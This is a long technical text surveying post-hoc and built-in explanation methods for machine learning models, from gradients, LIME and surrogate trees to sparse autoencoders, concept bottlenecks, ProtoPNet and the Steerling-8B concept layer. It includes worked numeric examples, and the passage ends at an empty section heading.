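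Even a method that passes may reveal very little. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions a model might be, given its prediction for one case and what people already know about it. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one of these functions. It is informative only if the remaining functions, as a set, are less able to fit random data than the original set. They prove that gradients and counterfactuals are not informative if all we know is that the model is differentiable.

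Suppose we know only that a differentiable function equals 5 at (1, 1) and has slopes of 5 and 2 there. Its value at (1.1, 1) could be anything, because the function could turn sharply right after the first point. But if we also know that its second derivative with respect to x1 never exceeds 1 in absolute value, the value must be between 5.495 and 5.505. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative when we know limits on the function's slope and curvature, and that counterfactuals become informative when we know a limit on its slope. A developer could disclose such limits, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole neighbourhood. Real networks are presumably smoother than the worst case in the proof, but the applicant can't learn from the gradient alone how smooth the bank's network is.

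### Explanations of untrained networks

The problem extends beyond pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that predicted the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of locations it tested.

The paper reports a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with entirely random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and found activations that correlated with whether a review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment with some success. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The correction doesn't help when an effect is well above chance but no larger than what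 the same analysis finds in a random network.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) shows that sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, also find meaningful-looking features in random transformers. Probes and sparse autoencoders are second models, closer to proxies than to dependence methods, so the risk extends beyond the dependence category.

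An explanation of a random network isn't necessarily false. Different words produce different activations even when the weights are random, so a probe can find information about sentiment in them. That doesn't mean the network learned to represent sentiment. Similarly, the gradient of a random network is its real slope, even if the resulting picture looks like a bird.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights and reporting how far the trained network's result exceeds theirs. Twenty random networks are enough to reach significance at the 5% level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21. In the paper's test on probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only one block, or rotate a layer's activations at random, to find out where an effect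 comes from. But these comparisons don't help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well, which the paper considers the deeper problem.

### Masks at the edge of the category

Some methods fit a mask to the inputs, much as GNNExplainer fits one to edges, to keep the output high while retaining as little of the input as possible. At (1, 1), a mask (m1, m2) turns f into 3·m1 + 2·m1·m2. A typical goal is to maximise

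3·m1 + 2·m1·m2 − λ·(m1 + m2)

where λ is the price of keeping an input. If λ is below 2, the best mask keeps both inputs. Between 2 and 3 it keeps only x1, and above 3 it keeps neither. The explanation therefore depends on the price as well as on the model.

Li and colleagues list mask methods under dependence, with other perturbation methods. Fitting a mask resembles training a proxy, since both adjust numbers to meet a goal, but a mask can't predict anything on its own. If someone deletes the target model, a proxy tree can still classify applicants, while a mask is only a list of numbers for one case. A mask fitted to a single input therefore belongs under dependence, as does GNNExplainer's mask over edges.

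The test is harder to apply when researchers train a network to produce masks. Zhang and colleagues describe such masking models, which are trained once and can then return a mask for any image in a single pass. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) found that masking models' maps changed as more of the classifier's layers were randomised, and that new classifiers did much worse when trained on images without the pixels that the maps marked as important. A masking model is a second model that has learned from the target, but it predicts explanations instead of the target's outputs. Li and colleagues' definition of a proxy, a model "for explaining the behavior of models", would cover it, although it doesn't imitate the target at all.

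Masking a network's internal connections can produce either a dependence method or a proxy. In one version, the analyst replaces the activations on the masked connections with values from a corrupted input, as in activation patching. The result, called a circuit, works only inside the full network. In another, the analyst sets the masked connections to zero and requires the rest to do the task without them. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls the remaining subnetwork a sheaf. Since a sheaf performs the task alone, in place of the full network, it is a proxy by the deletion test, even though all its weights come from the target.

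Chen and colleagues also found that very different masks can work equally well. They used GPT-2 on a task that involves completing sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom handed the bill to" with the right name. After finding one sheaf, they searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two sheaves had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both got every answer right.

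Removing the first sheaf and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second sheaf's connections remained. A set of connections can therefore be sufficient on its own but fail when other connections are present. Each sheaf validly describes something the network can do, but neither is the only mechanism behind the task.

### A category defined by what it excludes

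The definition of dependence does little to separate it from the other categories. LIME and influence functions also add operations to a model after training. Li and colleagues introduce proxies with the words "Unlike dependence", but the only difference they name is the second model. An analyst can sort a method by asking whether part of the model produces the explanation, whether a second model does, and whether a formula from the equations is enough. If all three answers are no, the method goes under dependence. This would explain why the category is so large and includes slopes, changed inputs and records of training.

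A narrower definition could give the category a distinguishing property. It would require every number in the explanation to be an output or derivative of the target model, or a simple combination of these, under changes the analyst specifies. Gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion, counterfactuals and activation patching all qualify. LIME doesn't, because its scores are the coefficients of a fitted linear model. A mask for a single input qualifies only in part, because the model's outputs guide the search for the mask but the result also depends on a penalty the analyst chooses.

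Guided backpropagation wouldn't qualify either. In the small network above, its scores of 3 and 6 are the exact slopes of 3·a, a network without unit b, rather than the slopes of 3·a − b. In effect, the method disconnects every unit whose slope is negative and explains the network that remains, so any weight that matters only through the disconnected units has no effect on the explanation.

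## Proxy methods, which explain through a second model

A proxy stands in for the target and, unlike a gradient or a mask, can make predictions on its own. People examine the proxy and assume that what they learn also holds for the target.

An analyst who builds a proxy has to choose a class of readable models, such as trees with at most 31 nodes. The analyst also chooses the region in which the proxy should match the target, which could be every possible input, the bank's past applications or the neighbourhood of one applicant. Finally, there has to be a measure of mismatch ℓ, such as 1 when the two models disagree and 0 when they agree. The proxy is the model g in the class G with the smallest average mismatch over the region:

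g* = argmin over g in G of the average of ℓ(f(x), g(x))

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes proxies in similar terms and explains why the region matters. A linear model can't follow a winding decision boundary everywhere, but it may follow a short stretch of it closely.

Fidelity is the degree to which a proxy's predictions agree with those of the original model. El Mekkaoui and colleagues distinguish it from accuracy, which is agreement with the true outcomes. If the bank's network wrongly predicts that an applicant will default, a proxy with perfect fidelity makes the same mistake.

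### LIME

The best-known proxy method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed to explain one prediction at a time. Its objective is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here ξ(x) is the explanation, L is the mismatch between f and g near the input x, π_x defines what counts as near, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

To explain how a classifier judged a document, LIME treats each word as a switch that is either on or off. It makes thousands of copies of the document, each of which keeps a random selection of the words, and runs the classifier on every copy. It gives each copy z a weight that falls with its distance D from the original:

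π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

LIME then fits a linear model g to the classifier's outputs by minimizing the weighted squared error, Σ π_x(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))², where z′ is the list of switches for copy z. The penalty Ω is infinite for any model that uses more than K words, which keeps the explanation short. Checking every set of K words would take too long, so LIME picks the words with lasso, a standard feature-selection method, and then fits their weights.

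With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction from Inception, a large image classifier, took about ten minutes.

The function f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 has only four on/off input patterns, so we can fit a linear model to all of them. If we weight the patterns equally, the best fit is 4·x1 + x2 − 0.5.

| x1 | x2 | f | Proxy | f minus proxy |
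|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Switching on x1 adds 3 when x2 is off and 5 when x2 is on, so the proxy gives x1 a weight of 4, the average. Switching on x2 adds 0 or 2, which averages 1. At (1, 1), the input we wanted to explain, the proxy predicts 4.5, but the original model outputs 5.

A common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variation in the target's output that the proxy reproduces. The squared errors add up to 1, and the squared distances of the four outputs from their mean of 2 add up to 18, so R² is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. If K is 1, the best proxy is 4·x1, which ignores x2 but still has an R² of 0.89.

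The weights also depend on the analyst's settings. If D is straight-line distance and σ is 1, the scores become about 4.46 and 1.46, and they approach 5 and 2 as σ shrinks. Ribeiro and colleagues' formula for the linear model has no intercept, and omitting the intercept from the equally weighted fit would give about 3.67 and 0.67. Other methods change these choices further. KernelSHAP uses different weights, C-LIME adds continuous noise to the input, and datamodels switch training examples, rather than features, on and off.

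Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that distinguished posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, the explanation gave high weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. This problem didn't lower the measured accuracy because the test posts had the same pattern.

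"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes cases in which LIME can't work. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone isn't in any one patch. And if the target model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. The paper suggests measuring the fit on the altered copies of the input and showing the result to the user.

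*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how this fit changes as the target becomes more complex. The R² of linear LIME fell sharply as a neural network gained layers. Ordinary decision trees stopped fitting well at two or three layers, while neural decision trees, which are more flexible, continued to fit well. However, a more flexible proxy is usually harder to read.

### What a good fit leaves open

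The linear proxy for f has an R² of 0.94 but leaves out the joint effect of x1 and x2. When x1 is 0, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the proxy's prediction by 1 but doesn't change f. A small tree has perfect fidelity on the four patterns. It returns 0 if x1 is off, 3 if only x1 is on and 5 if both are on. But perfect fidelity in one region doesn't guarantee a match outside it. At (0.5, 0.5), f is 2, which the tree can't return.

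Correlated features make this worse. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the real data, so only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. The proxy 5·x2 then matches f perfectly on this data, although x2 has no effect on f when x1 is 0.

Some researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement between predictions external fidelity. According to *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022), internal fidelity measures whether the two models give similar feature attributions. Comparing attributions would reveal the flaw in the proxy 5·x2, which attributes nothing to x1. It wouldn't reveal the flaw in the linear proxy 4·x1 + 1·x2 − 0.5, because the Shapley values at (1, 1) are 4 and 1 for both the proxy and f. Shapley values divide f's joint effect between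 the features, so they don't show that the proxy lacks it.

A small loss of fidelity can also remove what makes the original model useful. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear models to neural networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but lost the networks' advantage over simpler models. In several cases they even predicted the real outcomes less accurately than linear models trained directly on the data. A bank that uses a network because it captures joint effects should be wary of a linear proxy, even one with an R² of 0.94.

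### Trees, rule sets and distillation

A global proxy imitates the target over all the inputs people expect it to receive. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a way to extract decision trees from any classifier. The main difficulty is a shortage of data. If 404 patients pass through a balanced tree with 16 leaves, each leaf receives about 25 of them, too few to choose further splits reliably. The method therefore estimates how the inputs are distributed, generates new ones that would reach a given leaf, and uses the target to label them, much as TREPAN does.

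The table compares these trees with CART trees, a standard kind of decision tree. All scores are F1, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and equals 1 when there are no errors. The third column compares the target with the true outcomes, and the last two compare the trees with the target.

| Data | Target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity, extracted tree | Fidelity, CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
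| Breast cancer | Random forest | 0.966 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Neural network | 0.951 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Neural network | 0.988 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Random forest | 0.749 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Neural network | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The improvement over CART is often small. The trees are also not unique. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from one forest that predicted diabetes, an average of 52% of the corresponding nodes in any two trees were identical. Generating ten times as many inputs raised this to 67%.

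Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved in *How do I fool you?* that a proxy can have perfect fidelity and still use entirely different features from its target. Their proof uses two perfectly correlated inputs, one that the target uses and one that the proxy uses, much like the example of 5·x2. This contradicts what Bastani and colleagues wrote two years earlier, that a tree mirrors the target's computation as long as the approximation is good.

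Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such proxies mislead people. Using records of about 32,000 defendants, they built a set of rules that predicted who would flee or reoffend if released on bail. The rules used race and gender, which all the law students they surveyed wanted to exclude. The rules left out previous jail terms and missed court dates, which the students considered most relevant. The researchers then built three rule sets that imitated the original, and showed each of 41 students either the original or one of the imitations.

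| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The original rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the relevant features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the relevant features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups were very large. The fidelity scores were almost the same, so they didn't predict these differences. When six other students could request different views of the model, such as how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

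Fidelity can also differ between groups of people, which an average doesn't show. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) compared the fidelity of global proxies for particular subgroups with their average fidelity and found gaps of up to 13.5%. If the bank's tree agrees with its network on 95% of applicants overall, it may still often disagree with the network on applicants from a small minority.

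Distillation is a more general technique in which one model learns from another's outputs, often from its full probabilities instead of only its final choices. Suppose a network gives two applicants default probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 and refuses both. The probabilities show that the first decision was close, which can't be seen from the refusals alone. Developers mostly use distillation to make smaller models that need less computation. If the new model is another neural network, people can't read it either, so it explains nothing. Li and colleagues mention distillation into a soft decision tree, which is closer to something people can follow.

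Developers can also train the target model to be easier for a proxy to imitate. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) penalizes a network during training if imitating it would take a complicated decision tree. The resulting trees agreed with their networks on 89% of examples on average. Perfect agreement would be undesirable, according to the paper, because a network that behaves exactly like a small tree has no advantage over it.

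### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people shouldn't rely on proxies when decisions have serious consequences. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that imitates it.
2. If the imitation were perfect, people could use it instead, and nobody would need the black box.
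3. So if someone does need the black box, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
4. If people can't tell which explanations are wrong, they can't trust the explanations, and so they can't trust the black box either.

She gives the example of a proxy that agrees with the target 90% of the time and is therefore wrong 10% of the time.

Perfect imitations exist for some models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer that turns any random forest into the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs. Even that tree may be far too large to read, so a perfect copy doesn't always make the original unnecessary. This weakens a reply Rudin could make, that the bank should then use the tree.

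Local proxies are a clearer exception to the claim that a perfect imitation would replace the original. A ReLU network is exactly linear wherever the same units stay switched on, so a linear proxy can match it perfectly near one applicant. The bank would still need the network for everyone else.

People can detect some wrong explanations, so the claim that they can't tell which ones are wrong is also too strong. The bank can run both the network and the tree on each application and compare their decisions. If they agree on 90% of 10,000 applications, the bank can identify the other 1,000 and avoid using the tree to explain them. The check misses cases where the two models reach the same decision for different reasons.

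Rudin's stronger argument is that a proxy can match the target model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. Lakkaraju and Bastani demonstrated the opposite error, in which a proxy hides a feature that the target model does use.

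Both errors are possible because the proxy only has to match the target on realistic data, where some features can substitute for others. Two models that agree on every possible input, including unrealistic ones, must respond to race in the same way. An analyst can therefore test for this kind of error by changing only a defendant's race and checking whether the two models still agree. This test requires access to the target, and some of the altered cases may be unlike anything in the target's training data.

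Other replies accept that proxies are inaccurate but argue that they can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that readable models also simplify the world they describe, and that scientists learn from simplifications as long as they know where the simplifications are wrong. This comparison works for research but not for an applicant refused by a bank. If the bank made the decision with a readable model, that model shows the applicant the actual basis for the refusal, even though it may simplify the world, while a proxy might not show that basis.

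Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, sets a more demanding standard. On the view of idealization she applies, a distortion is acceptable if it affects only things that make no difference. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect the result. She concludes that leading feature-importance methods, including LIME, often fail this standard. The linear proxy for f also fails it, because it omits a joint effect worth 2 of the 5 units of output.

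Proxies can still be useful. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) describes a study in which people edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident about them. Seeing the weights of a linear model trained on BERT's predictions helped them do this, but explanations from LIME and integrated gradients didn't. People who know that a proxy is only an approximation can use it to form guesses about the target model and test them.

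Rudin suggests calling proxies "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would be more accurate for most of the trees and rule sets here. She also doubts that black boxes are needed as often as people think, and reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does.

### Proxies inside the network

A proxy can also replace part of a network instead of the whole. A sparse autoencoder, for example, rebuilds a vector of activations h from a few features:

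z = ReLU(W·h + b), ĥ = V·z + c

Here z lists the strengths of the features, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make ‖h − ĥ‖² small, usually with a penalty on the size of z so that most of its entries are zero. Researchers then try to interpret each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it.

A sparse autoencoder copies a model's activations, not its outputs. To measure what the copy loses, researchers replace the original activation h with the reconstruction ĥ and let the rest of the network run. OpenAI researchers did this with GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

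A transcoder imitates the calculation in a feed-forward layer. It predicts the layer's output from its input, using a small number of active features. In 2025, Anthropic researchers working on circuit tracing trained transcoders to replace all the feed-forward layers of a language model, while keeping its attention layers. They called the result a replacement model. The best version for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original about half the time.

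This fidelity is low compared with that of the trees above, although choosing among tens of thousands of tokens is much harder than choosing between two classes. To study a particular prompt, the researchers added the transcoders' errors back in and fixed the attention patterns at their original values. This corrected version reproduces the original output exactly, but only by construction, and the errors remain unexplained. The researchers therefore tested their explanations by changing features inside the original model and checking whether its output changed as the replacement model predicted.

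*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) combines measures of fit with this kind of intervention. It studies models that receive a table of labelled examples and predict the labels of new rows. For one of them, TabPFNv2, the proxy is a vote among the labelled rows, with each row's label weighted by the attention from the new row to that row in layer 9, counting from zero. If a new applicant's attention is 0.7 on a past customer who defaulted and 0.3 on customers who repaid, the proxy predicts a 70% chance of default.

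They call a proxy faithful if it meets four conditions:

- Its probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target's.
- Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the target's.
- Its choices agree with the target's at a Cohen's κ of at least 0.8, where κ is agreement corrected for chance.
- It survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model the rule names.

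The vote met all four conditions on 40 of 49 datasets. For a second model, TabICLv2, they averaged the internal vectors of each class and assigned every new row to the nearest average. This rule met the conditions on 43 datasets. For a third model, Mitra, the best rule they found was a vote, which was 4.5 points less accurate than Mitra itself.

The interventions provide evidence beyond the fit itself. Making TabPFNv2's attention uniform in the ninth layer reduced its accuracy from 0.87 to 0.49, no better than always guessing the most common class. The rules also predicted weaknesses. For example, flipping the labels of the rows that receive the most attention damaged TabPFNv2's predictions.

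Even so, several rules fit the evidence about equally well. On TabICLv2, the nearest-average rule had an accuracy of 0.854, a vote among the five nearest rows 0.856 and a linear classifier 0.859, compared with 0.864 for the model itself. Biloš and colleagues preferred the nearest average because it has no parameters to fit and shows how the model arranges the classes. They describe their rules as reproducing the models' behaviour, not as claims about internal computation.

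*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes the same problem in sparse autoencoders, where a feature may help to reconstruct an activation without being a causal unit in the model's computation. The paper develops a competing approach, but the point follows from the autoencoder's training objective, which rewards good reconstruction whether or not the model's later layers use the feature.

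### TCAV and trained explainers

Li and colleagues list TCAV as a proxy method, although it relies mostly on derivatives of the target. TCAV measures how a concept that people choose, such as stripes, affects a network's score for a class, such as zebras. Researchers collect images with and without stripes, record the activations they produce in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. TCAV then computes the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction would raise the network's zebra score.

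Suppose the layer has two activations, h1 and h2, and the rest of the network computes the zebra score as 3·h1 + 2·h1·h2. The slopes are 3 + 2·h2 and 2·h1. If the direction for stripes is (−0.6, 0.8), four zebra images might give these results:

| Activations (h1, h2) | Slopes | Change in score per unit step towards stripes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (5, 2) | −1.4 |
| (3, 1) | (5, 6) | 1.8 |
| (2, 0) | (3, 4) | 1.4 |
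| (1, 0) | (3, 2) | −0.2 |

Two of the four changes are positive, so the TCAV score is 50%. The score doesn't distinguish between −0.2 and −1.4, because it counts only the signs.

Li and colleagues presumably classed TCAV as a proxy method because its linear classifier is a second model. But that classifier predicts whether an image contains stripes, not whether the network will classify it as a zebra. TCAV doesn't measure how closely the classifier matches the network's output, and it needs the network itself to compute the slopes and the score. It fits better under dependence, as a derivative in a direction that researchers have learned from examples.

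Trained explainers are harder to classify. In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training examples pair activations with questions and correct answers, for instance about a persona assigned in the prompt. After training, a person can ask about new activations and get an answer in words.

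Like a trained masking model, the explainer fits the survey's broad definition of a proxy but doesn't imitate the target. It is trained to match correct answers that come from what researchers already know about the prompts. It could therefore give a plausible answer by guessing what such a prompt usually leads to, even if the target did something else. Measuring its fidelity requires a separate test of whether its answers predict the target's behaviour.

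In 2023, OpenAI researchers developed a method that describes single neurons and tests the descriptions. GPT-4 wrote a description of what activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on other text, and the researchers compared its predictions with the real values. More than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The description and the model that reads it together form a proxy for the neuron because they predict its activation, whereas the model that writes the description isn't a proxy.

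## Composition methods, whose explanations are part of the model

Li and colleagues list composition, in which part of the model itself produces the explanation, in two rows of their table. One row is for self-interpretable models, which compute the output from the explanation, as a small decision tree for loan decisions does. The other is for self-generated explanations, where the model makes a prediction and also writes a reason for it, but the prediction might not depend on that reason.

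Li and colleagues argue that if a model bases its decisions on its built-in explanation, the explanation is "without doubt trustworthy". The condition is essential, but they leave it out a few paragraphs later, when they call the explanations of self-interpretable models trustworthy in general. Suppose the bank trains a network with two branches, one that returns a decision and one that writes a sentence in the style of its loan officers. If someone removes the second branch after training, every decision stays the same. The decisions therefore don't depend on the sentence, which can be false even though the network produced it.

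Gao and colleagues define a method as intrinsic only if the model computes its output through the method's interpretable parts, so that changing those parts changes the output.

### Additive models

An additive model computes a separate function of each input and adds up the results. Many versions also allow functions of two inputs:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Each single-input function is a curve that people can plot. The bank could see, for example, that predicted risk falls as income rises to 50,000 and is flat after that. Explainable boosting machines learn these functions with boosted decision trees, and neural additive models use a small neural network for each one. Reading the whole model takes longer as inputs are added, since 30 inputs give 30 curves and 435 possible pairs of inputs.

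The function f(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1·x2 already has this form, with one term for x1 and one for the pair. However, the same function also equals

−0.5 + 4·x1 + x2 + 2·(x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5)

which gives −0.5, 4, 1 and 0.5 at (1, 1), instead of 3 and 2. In this version x2 has a term of its own. Both versions return the same output for every input, so the choice between them is a convention. A common one requires each pair term to average zero over either input. If each input is 0 or 1 equally often, that selects the second version.

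Self-explaining neural networks, another design that Gao and colleagues describe, multiply each interpretable concept by a coefficient that can depend on the whole input. We can write f this way, as (3 + 2·x2)·x1. The explanation at (1, 1) is then a single term, x1 with a coefficient of 5, which doesn't show that the coefficient depends on x2. To limit this problem, training penalizes coefficients that change quickly from one input to the next. Backpack language models similarly store several fixed "sense vectors" for each word and make predictions from a weighted sum of them, but an ordinary transformer sets the weights. People can see which senses contributed to a prediction, but not why the transformer gave them those weights.

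### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Pixels and bank transactions are poor units for an explanation, even an exact one. Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predict concepts that people have named, then predict the output from those concepts alone:

x → c → y

For example, the bank's network might turn two years of transactions into scores for "stable income" and "high debt", and a linear layer might turn those scores into a probability of default. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the outcomes, so it uses one loss for errors in the predicted concepts and another for errors in the predicted outcomes.

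Developers can train the two stages separately or minimize both losses together. Koh and colleagues compared these options on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. A standard network misclassified about 17.5% of the photographs, while a bottleneck model misclassified about 20% with joint training and 24% with separate training. Joint training is more accurate partly because the second stage's loss can change the concept scores, but this also lets the scores carry information about things other than the concept.

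This problem is called concept leakage. Suppose two applicants both have a stable income, and the network scores them 0.91 and 0.99 on that concept. Both scores round to yes, but if the next layer gives "stable income" a weight of 50, their contributions to the output differ by 4. That difference could encode something else, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. In that case, the explanation's arithmetic would be correct, but it would attribute the neighbourhood's effect to stable income.

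In 2021, Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to recognize two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5, then used its scores to predict whether other digits were odd or even. The right answer to both concept questions is "no" for all of those digits, so the scores should have been useless, but a classifier that used them did well above chance. Separate training doesn't prevent this, because the scores can carry extra information even if no loss term encourages this.

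One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it on, which removes the decimals. This usually lowers accuracy, because the chosen concepts rarely contain all the information the task requires. Hybrid models therefore add a side channel for the rest. Gao and colleagues describe a hybrid language model, CB-LLM, whose side channel is trained against a second network that learns to recover the concepts from it. This makes the model less likely to bypass the concepts through the side channel. Concept embedding models instead represent each concept with a vector. This also recovers accuracy, but a vector can carry more unlabelled information than a single number.

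### Prototypes that don't mean what they seem to

ProtoPNet, from 2019, classifies an image by comparing its parts with prototypes, which are parts of training images that it has selected during training. A typical explanation is that a bird is a certain species because its head looks like this head and its wing looks like that wing. If the squared distance between an image part and a prototype in the network's internal space is d², their similarity is

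log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. The network takes the highest similarity for each prototype anywhere in the image, and a linear layer adds these up into a score for each species. At d² = 0.1 the similarity is about 2.4, and at d² = 1 it is about 0.7. On bird photographs, ProtoPNet lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with the ordinary networks it was built on.

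ProtoPNet belongs under composition because an input's similarities to the prototypes determine the model's decision. Li and colleagues classify prototype methods as proxies. That suits some of them, such as ABELE, which generates example images to explain an already trained classifier, but ProtoPNet doesn't imitate another model.

The model does use these similarities in its computation, but they may not measure what people see. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in 2021. When they added imperceptible noise to a photograph of a bird, a prototype of a head matched the bird's stomach. They also trained a ProtoPNet on a dataset in which the images of only some species had been JPEG-compressed. The similarity scores then depended heavily on the compression, which is almost invisible. A person who saw two matching heads would not guess that the network was responding to compression artefacts.

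Explanations like these can also make wrong predictions convincing. In a 2022 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people who saw ProtoPNet's explanation of a wrong prediction thought the prediction was correct slightly more than half the time.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggested adding compressed images to the training data of every species, which helps against that artefact. Meike Nauta and colleagues proposed a more general check, in which they alter the colour, texture or shape of an image part and measure how much its similarity to the prototype falls. This can show, for example, that a match depends on colour. But it adds a dependence method to a model whose own explanations were supposed to be enough.

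### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs has applied the idea of a concept bottleneck to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues described in August 2026. The model generates text in blocks of 64 tokens by filling in masked positions, and it has a concept layer just before its output.

At each position, the transformer produces a vector h. An ordinary language model multiplies h by a vector W_y for each token y in its vocabulary to get that token's score. Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts:

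h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of vectors for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position. The residual ε is whatever remains. Since the output layer is linear, each token's score divides in the same way:

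score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

This equation is always exact because the residual makes up any difference between the concepts' contributions and the total. Suppose a token has a score of 5, made up of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual. If all the concept vectors were replaced with random ones that contributed −7 and 2, the residual would become 10 and the total would still be 5. Because the three parts always add up to h, removing the concept layer from the finished model and passing h straight to the output layer wouldn't change any predictions. Anthropic's replacement model reproduced its target's output in much the same way, by adding the errors back in.

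*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model, compares the concept layer to a sparse autoencoder. It warns that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. The training partly addresses this objection, though the exact equation doesn't. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped some of the residual during training, at a rate of 10% and later 30%, so the model had to learn to predict tokens with less of it. This pushed the transformer to produce vectors that the concepts could mostly account for. Adding a sparse autoencoder to a finished model doesn't have this effect.

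People can also edit the concepts. Setting a concept to zero while keeping the residual fixed changes the token's score by exactly the amount the equation attributes to that concept. If the software recalculates the residual instead, the new residual cancels the change and the score stays the same.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* overstates what the concept layer does when it states that the layer forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts. Nobody named the concepts in û, and the residual ε isn't made of concepts. In a test on a smaller model, removing the residual reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, from about 36% to 31%. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual.

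They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the scores, or 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. Both percentages count named and unnamed concepts together. They are also calculated from the absolute values of the contributions, which can make the residual look less important than it is. For example, if named concepts contribute 10, unnamed ones −9 and the residual 1, the total score is 2. The concepts' share is 19/20, or 95%, but without the residual the score would be half as large.

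### What the concept layer costs

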